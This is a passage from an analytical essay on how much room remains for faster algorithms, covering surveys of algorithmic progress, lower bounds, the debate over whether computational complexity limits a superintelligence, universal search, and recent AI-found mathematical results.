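The share of known algorithm families that improved in a given decade fell from 33% in the 1970s to 7% in the 2010s. Liu, who worked with Thompson at MIT, searched for lower bounds to see whether researchers were running out of room for faster algorithms. For 64% of the 113 families, the best algorithm matched a lower bound. For another 15%, the gap was smaller than a factor of n.

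The 64% overstates how much anyone has proven. Liu assumed that P ≠ NP and counted NP-hard problems as optimal if their best known algorithms took exponential time. The travelling salesman problem therefore counts as optimal, although an exponential algorithm with a smaller base could be far faster than today's. Some of Liu's other lower bounds depend on SETH, which is probably false.

Liu found matching polynomial bounds for 50 families, or 44% of the total. In 32 of these, the best algorithm takes linear time, which is optimal because every algorithm has to read the input. For linear programming, factoring and matrix multiplication, Liu found no lower bound higher than the time needed to read the input.

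In later papers from the same group, Rome and colleagues repeat the 64%, but *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that around half of the problems have optimal algorithms. The share is probably lower among all computational problems because, as Liu points out, textbook problems are unusually well studied.

Accepting approximate answers can create new room for improvement. Finding the shortest route for one travelling salesman problem with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. If a detour is never shorter than the direct path, an algorithm that takes about n³ steps for n stops can find a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Li and colleagues found that approximation has substantially lowered the running time for only about a fifth of 118 problems. But it brings between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard ones down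 to polynomial time.

### Grace's six domains

In her 2013 survey, Grace looked at measured performance instead of worst-case bounds. She covered SAT solving, board games, factoring, physics simulations, optimization and machine learning, and concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength over four decades, and Go programs about one handicap stone a year over three. In both games, hardware seemed to explain about half the progress, though the chess estimates were noisy. Physics simulations showed a similar split, and some mixed-integer solvers had doubled in speed every year. Grace couldn't separate the effects of hardware and algorithms for factoring, and for machine learning she mostly reported accuracy, which was improving ever more slowly. Her overall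 figure therefore comes mainly from games, simulations and optimization.

The figure also depends on the scale. Within a certain range, each doubling of a chess program's speed adds a similar number of Elo points, so Elo gains are roughly proportional to the logarithm of the speedup. If hardware becomes 10,000 times faster, an algorithmic gain half as large in Elo is equivalent to a speedup of 100 times, not 5,000.

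Measured this way, the medians from the MIT survey fit Grace's range fairly well. Sherry and Thompson estimate that hardware has improved about 50,000-fold since 1978, or roughly 32% a year. On a logarithmic scale, the median algorithm family improved about a fifth as much as hardware for inputs of a thousand items, half as much for a million and nine tenths as much for a billion.

Grace describes her paper as a collection of first glances. She had little data on how many people worked on each problem or for how long, so her figures can't show how much faster progress would be with more researchers.

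### How famous successes inflate the picture

In Grace's SAT data, the apparent rate of progress can depend heavily on which formulas are chosen. For 189 formulas that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011, the fastest solver's time fell by an average of 19% a year. Grace also reproduces a list that João Marques-Silva chose to illustrate rapid progress. One formula on it took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a fall of about 82% a year. The list also includes a formula that no solver finished within 3,000 seconds in any of those years, but people who want to illustrate progress have no reason to quote it. Selection may not explain the whole difference between 19% and 82%, because the list covers an earlier period and it is unclear which computers Marques-Silva used.

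The same thing happened with linear programming. The 2010 report to the US president used Grötschel's 43,000-fold gain on one model to support a claim that algorithms had improved far more than processors "in many areas". Bixby's average gain over a large collection of models was 13 times smaller. Sherry and Thompson object that even linear programming as a whole is only one example. For inputs of a million items, 70% of algorithm families did not improve faster than hardware, but someone who took examples only from the 14% with exponential speed-ups would conclude that algorithms always do.

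Their own survey has a related bias because it measures progress from the first published algorithm, which was often a brute-force method that would never have been practical on large inputs. Much of the improvement in the top 14% reflects how slow those first algorithms were.

Grace recommends relying on competitions rather than retrospective comparisons, and on problems singled out before the progress happened. She adds that even these can mislead, because researchers tend to improve whatever is easy to measure.

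### Past gains as a guide to future ones

If past gains predicted future ones, rates of progress would be fairly steady. In these cases they weren't:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming solvers | 66% a year (1988–2004) | 12% a year (2001–2020) |
| Factoring record | 5.5 digits a year (two decades to about 2010) | About 2.3 digits a year (from 232 digits in December 2009 to 270 in September 2026) |
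| Matrix multiplication exponent | Fell by 0.43 (1969–1990) | Fell by 0.004 (1990 to early October 2026), then by 0.12 within days |
| Families with a better algorithm | 33% (1970s) | 7% (2010s) |

The two solver figures come from different methods, which exaggerates the slowdown. But some slowing is inevitable when a problem has a limit, because each gain leaves less room for the next. The maximum subarray problem, for example, is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In 1977 the best method took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982 Joseph Kadane had found one that reads the list once, keeps a running sum, and starts again whenever the sum falls below zero. For a million numbers, this is a trillion times faster, and no further improvement in the growth rate is possible. The gain averages 87% a year from 1977 to 2021, although all of it came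 by 1982.

When the limit is unknown, nobody can tell how much room is left. The best algorithm of 1990 for multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows was about 315 times faster than the school method, ignoring constants. If n^2.25 is the true limit, a factor of 3.2 remained, so researchers had covered 83% of the distance on a logarithmic scale. Those who expected an exponent of 2 would have estimated 62%. Neither figure would have helped them predict when the remaining improvements would come.

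Measured solver times show a milder form of the same slowing. Between the SAT competitions Grace studied, solving times fell by 24% a year for formulas that had first taken more than 100 seconds, but by only 9% for those that had first taken less than one second. Solvers may have less room to improve on already easy formulas. Part of the difference could be chance, since a formula that happens to be unusually slow in one competition will tend to be faster in the next.

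Sherry and Thompson provide the best available base rates for large theoretical improvements. Between 1940 and 2019, an algorithm family whose best algorithm took about n³ steps had a 1.55% chance per year of improving to about n². A family at about n² had a 0.5% chance per year of reaching n. If those rates continued for 20 years, about 27% of the cubic families and 10% of the quadratic ones would improve by that much. For human researchers, these estimates are probably too high, because the averages include the unusually productive 1970s and some of the remaining families are already at their limit. The data end before AI models began finding new algorithms, so the rates may not apply at all to progress made by AI.

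## How much of the gap a superintelligence could close

A superintelligence would be an AI system much better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. One reason to expect it to find far faster algorithms is the argument from scarcity, which has four steps:

1. Researchers have proven few limits on how fast algorithms can be.
2. Algorithms have already improved enormously.
3. Therefore, large improvements may remain.
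4. A superintelligence could find them.

### From "not proven hard" to "easy"

The first step is true for general-purpose computers, but it gives little support to the third. The lack of a hardness proof is meaningful evidence only if researchers would probably have found one if the problem were hard. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a problem has a much faster algorithm. Suppose also that, if it doesn't, researchers had a 1% chance of proving this by now. Learning that there is no proof should raise your estimate from 50% to 50.25%.

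The lack of a proof that a problem is hard doesn't show that it is easy. If you picked a function of 20 bits at random, nobody would know how to prove that it needs a large circuit, but it almost certainly would, because Shannon's counting argument shows that almost all functions do. That argument doesn't show that factoring and scheduling are hard, because they aren't random functions and have structure that a clever algorithm might use.

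The second step holds for only some problems, since algorithms for just under half of the textbook problems Sherry and Thompson surveyed had barely improved. Past gains can also leave less room for further improvement, as with sorting.

In the third step, "may remain" only means that nobody has ruled out large improvements. Planning for them requires a probability, which the first two steps don't provide. We can also be much more confident that some problem has a faster algorithm than that a particular one does. If ten problems each had an independent 10% chance of a breakthrough, the chance of at least one breakthrough would be about 65%, but any given problem would probably not have one.

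A superintelligence could find a faster algorithm only if one exists. It might also close the gap by proving that the known algorithm is already optimal.

### The argument that complexity limits AI

The writer Ramez Naam, by contrast, argues that even a very intelligent AI would make slow progress, because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. His main example, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take about N² steps for a system of size N.

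Naam applies the same reasoning to AI research. Suppose designing an AI of intelligence N takes N² units of work, and an AI twice as intelligent as its designers does two units in the time they take to do one. In that time, it can design an AI of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, only 70% of its own. In a follow-up post, Naam presents a reader's spreadsheet in which intelligence levels off under almost every assumption that makes difficulty grow faster than linearly.

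Gwern Branwen replies that an AI could at least copy itself, so its successor needn't be less intelligent. The spreadsheet also holds computing power fixed, but a capable AI could acquire more. And intelligence doesn't have to grow forever to matter, as long as it levels off well above the human level.

Branwen also notes that you can avoid a problem's worst case by accepting an approximate answer, exploiting the structure of typical inputs, or changing the task. For example, warehouse robots don't need good vision if the floor is marked with barcodes. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A superintelligence could therefore shorten that tour by at most 0.0474%, even though nobody knows how hard the travelling salesman problem is in the worst case.

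Small advantages can also have large effects. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If there were no draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Chess has too many possible games for either player to search them all.

Branwen's reply is a good answer to Naam, but it doesn't support the argument from scarcity. Approximation, special cases and extra hardware let an AI get useful answers without a faster general algorithm. These are reasons to think a superintelligence could be very powerful even if it closed none of the gaps between known algorithms and proven limits.

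### A complexity theorist's objection

In a 2016 discussion of the essay, a pseudonymous commenter called lazygraduatestudent, who claimed to study complexity theory, accepted most of Branwen's points but thought they went too far. Many problems are hard in practice, and complexity theory gives reasons to expect them to stay hard. One example is working out who would win a game of Go from a random position if both sides played perfectly. The commenter suspected that a computer made from the whole galaxy might not solve this before the heat death of the universe. But an AI doesn't need to solve it to play better than humans, who can't solve it either.

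Branwen answered that random Go positions don't come up naturally, and that in real problems an AI could often control what it couldn't predict. The commenter replied that hard problems do come up naturally, and named flight scheduling, theorem proving, finding bugs in programs and protein folding. Protein folding turned out to be a poor example, because Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted the shapes of many natural proteins accurately without solving the general problem, much as Branwen's argument would suggest.

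The commenter's best example was that two people with simple devices that only edit and encrypt text could, in theory, keep their messages secret even from a superintelligence. Branwen pointed out that real spies attack the devices instead of the mathematics. The commenter agreed, but said that an AI that needs physical access to a device isn't omnipotent, and that people then know what to guard.

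But the commenter's example uses RSA encryption, which nobody has proved secure, so it assumes that there is no fast factoring algorithm for a superintelligence to find. The commenter did say that the claim depended on "plausible cryptographic assumptions". People who argue that computational hardness limits AI therefore face the same shortage of proofs as people who expect large gains.

### How large the gains could be

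The possible gain varies enormously between problems. The "best case" in this table is the lower bound for sorting and matrices, and a hypothetical algorithm for 3-SAT and factoring. The figures ignore constant factors, except those for sorting.

| Task | Best known algorithm | Best case | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a million items by comparisons | 19 million comparisons | 18.5 million comparisons | 2.5% |
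| Multiply matrices with 10,000 rows, using arithmetic circuits | 10^9 operations | 10^9 operations, if OpenAI's lower bound holds | None |
| Multiply the same matrices by any method | 10^9 operations | 10^8 operations | 10-fold |
| Solve 3-SAT with 1,000 variables | 10^116 steps | 3 × 10^9 steps, with a 2^√n algorithm | 10^107-fold |
| Factor a 2,048-bit number | 10^35 steps | 9 × 10^9 steps, with an n³ algorithm | 10^25-fold |

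For comparison sorting, a superintelligence could only improve the implementation or leave the model, as radix sort does.

For multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices, an exponent of 2 would mean 10 times fewer operations than the current exponent of 2.25, and about 30 times fewer than the exponent that held until October 2026. But standard libraries still use the school method, which takes a trillion multiplications at this size. So most of the room for practical improvement lies between the school method and algorithms that already exist in theory. A superintelligence could help by finding a version of these algorithms with small constants, even without lowering the exponent.

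The time needed to move data also limits the speedup. Suppose again that a chip performs 100 operations in the time it takes to move one number to or from main memory. Reading two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices and writing their product moves 300 million numbers, which takes as long as 30 billion operations. The school method performs about two trillion operations, counting additions. If the school method keeps the chip fully busy, no algorithm can be more than about 67 times faster on that chip, whatever its exponent.

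For 3-SAT with 1,000 variables, the best earlier randomized algorithm takes about 1.307^1,000, or 10^116, steps. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would need about three billion, which would take three seconds at a billion steps a second. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, and its existence would contradict even the satisfiability hypothesis, the proposed replacement for ETH. The algorithms claimed in October don't help at this size.

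Even a 2^√n algorithm wouldn't replace today's solvers. It would take about 10^30 steps on a formula with 10,000 variables, and industrial formulas can have millions. However, it could break some encryption. If an attack on a 128-bit cipher could be written as a 3-SAT formula with 4,000 variables, solving it would take about 10^19 steps, compared with about 3 × 10^38 to try every key. A hundred thousand processors, each running a billion steps per second, could do that in little more than a day.

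Factoring has the widest range of plausible outcomes. The number field sieve might already be close to optimal, in which case even a superintelligence would have to wait for quantum computers. At the other extreme, an algorithm that factored an n-bit number in n³ steps would break a 2,048-bit key in seconds. A smaller breakthrough could also be enough. Lowering the exponent in L-notation from 1/3 to 1/4, with the same constant of 1.923, would reduce the work for that key from about 10^35 steps to 5 × 10^22. That is about a fifteenth of the work the formula gives, with the exponent at 1/3, for RSA-250, which people factored in 2020. In 2013, Joux made the same reduction for discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic.

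### Universal search

For many problems, researchers already have an algorithm with the best possible growth rate. Leonid Levin published the idea, now called universal search, in 1973. It applies to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as factoring:

1. List every program in some programming language, and run them all side by side.
2. Give a program that is ℓ bits long about one step in every 2^ℓ.
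3. Whenever a program produces an output, check whether it is a correct solution. Stop at the first one that is.

Suppose the best factoring program is 1,000 bits long and takes T steps. Universal search, which runs every program in parallel and checks their outputs, gives this program one step in every 2^1,000. It therefore finds the factors within about 2^1,000 × T steps, plus a similar multiple of the time needed to check the answer. That multiplier doesn't grow with the length of the input, so if any program factors numbers in polynomial time, universal search already does too.

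Universal search is useless in practice because of its constant factor. Even for a program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, the constant has 302 digits, and a typical factoring program is far longer. The search also never stops on a problem with no solution, such as an unsatisfiable formula, unless it accepts checkable proofs that no solution exists.

In 2002 Marcus Hutter described a variant of Levin's search that also searches for proofs about programs. On large enough inputs, it takes about five times as long as any program with a suitable proof of its correctness and running time. But finding that proof adds a fixed amount of time that is at least as impractical as the constant factor in Levin's search.

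The huge constant comes from trying programs blindly. Human researchers avoided it when they developed the number field sieve because they understood enough number theory to ignore almost all other programs. A superintelligence would have to narrow the search in the same way to find better algorithms. Nobody knows whether the best algorithms follow from ideas that a very capable mathematician could reach step by step, or some are short programs that work for reasons almost impossible to discover.

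Universal search therefore changes how to read the fourth step of the argument from scarcity. Levin's algorithm already has the best growth rate for factoring, so a superintelligence's remaining task is to find one with a constant small enough to use. Its intelligence helps only as far as it shortens that search.

### What AI has found so far

OpenAI's October 2026 release is the largest test so far of whether AI can find results that humans missed. Its 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results, about one family for every 11 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model tried. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so the successes didn't need an enormous search.

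According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), a sign error in one proof led to the withdrawal of three manuscripts, and OpenAI revised 14 others.

Only some of the manuscripts concern algorithms, and there doesn't seem to be a published count. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) lists theoretical computer science alongside algebra, number theory, logic and topology. The release includes some of the most surprising algorithms in recent decades, such as the new methods for multiplying matrices and integers. But nobody can work out a success rate for algorithms without knowing how many of the 4,000 problems were about finding a faster one.

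The same applies to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August. Its topics include coding theory, arithmetic circuits, quantum complexity, lattice cryptography and several areas of pure mathematics. According to Scientific American, experts who read the paper said two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. If the experts are right, humans may have been closer to some of these results than the announcement suggested.

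### Hard problems with easy solutions

Some problems may look hard mainly because people stopped working on them. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is about networks that you can't disconnect by cutting a single connection. It states that every such network has a set of loops that together use each connection exactly twice. The proof shows that eight loops are always enough.

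In its prompt, OpenAI allowed up to 64 AI agents to work in parallel and told the model to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. The proof was short and mostly combined and extended methods that people had already tried. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks a problem's reputation for difficulty can help keep it unsolved by discouraging experts and students from working on it. He expects language models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

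If Sutherland is right, decades without progress are weaker evidence of hardness than they seem, because fewer people may have been trying than outsiders assume. This matters less for problems such as SAT and matrix multiplication, which have attracted constant attention. Even so, a much better exponent for matrix multiplication turned out to have a 13-page proof, so a lack of progress despite constant attention doesn't guarantee that further progress is hard.

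The successes are weaker evidence about the problems that remain. AI models solve the easiest problems on a list first, so the next generation of models will be more capable, but many of the easy problems will already be solved.

### Closing gaps from below

AI models have also begun to narrow gaps by proving lower bounds. If OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication is correct, treating the whole gap of September 2026 as potential speed-up for arithmetic circuits would have overestimated that speed-up tenfold for matrices with 10,000 rows.

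For a Fourier transform of a million points, OpenAI's n√(log n) method would take about 4.5 times fewer steps than the standard one, ignoring constants. Root.cz reports a matching lower bound for linear circuits, whose gates can only add numbers and multiply them by constants, so no further improvement in the growth rate would be possible in that model.

For many problems, a superintelligence might narrow the gap mostly by proving higher lower bounds, not by finding much faster algorithms. This would still help researchers, who could stop looking for improvements that don't exist. To prove such bounds for general-purpose computers, it would probably have to find new methods of proof, since the known barriers apply to an AI's proofs as much as to a human's.

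### Theory and practical speed

So far, the most striking theoretical algorithms from AI have sped up almost nothing. Anthropic's paper states that its 3-SAT algorithm has no bearing on solving formulas in practice, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026).

The practical gains have come from AI agents that write and tune code, as with the specialized SAT solvers and the factoring of RSA-260. Fivefold or tenfold gains are tiny compared with 10^25, but people can use them immediately. Repeating this work for thousands of programs seems much less speculative than hoping for a polynomial-time factoring algorithm.

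One reason for the difference is that the goal in the theoretical problems is a better growth rate, and an AI has no reason to keep the constants small unless the task rewards it. A superintelligence could instead be asked for the fastest program at a particular input size. Nobody has a good theory of how much faster programs could get at a fixed size, because big-O notation ignores the constant factors, which matter there.

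### Faster algorithms for AI itself

AI companies also want algorithms that train and run AI models with less computing power. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of language models has doubled about every six months, a compromise between two figures. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, but left out improvements made after the main training. An informal analysis found that the cost of running equally good models had halved every 3.6 months since late 2021, but this includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. If efficiency kept doubling every six months, it would improve about a million-fold in ten years. The past rate doesn't show whether that much improvement is possible, just as the rapid progress of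 linear programming solvers in the 1990s didn't show how long it would last.

A superintelligence might not be able to find these improvements just by thinking. You can confirm that a matrix algorithm is faster by counting its operations, but you usually have to train a model to learn whether a new training method works. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) tested several improvements on a small language model with 165 million parameters. Three that work at any scale together cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 3.5. Earlier research suggests that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 for large models, but by much less for small ones.

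If the largest gains appear only at scale, an AI with limited hardware could miss them. Tom Davidson, who has written about the same question, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson accepts that this may work for experiments on dozens or hundreds of modern chips, which are small only by the standards of leading companies. His team's evidence is limited because they tested one small model and measured only how well it predicted text. But it adds a practical condition to the fourth step of the argument from scarcity, which is that a superintelligence would need enough computing power to test its ideas for AI training methods, as well as the ability to come up with them.
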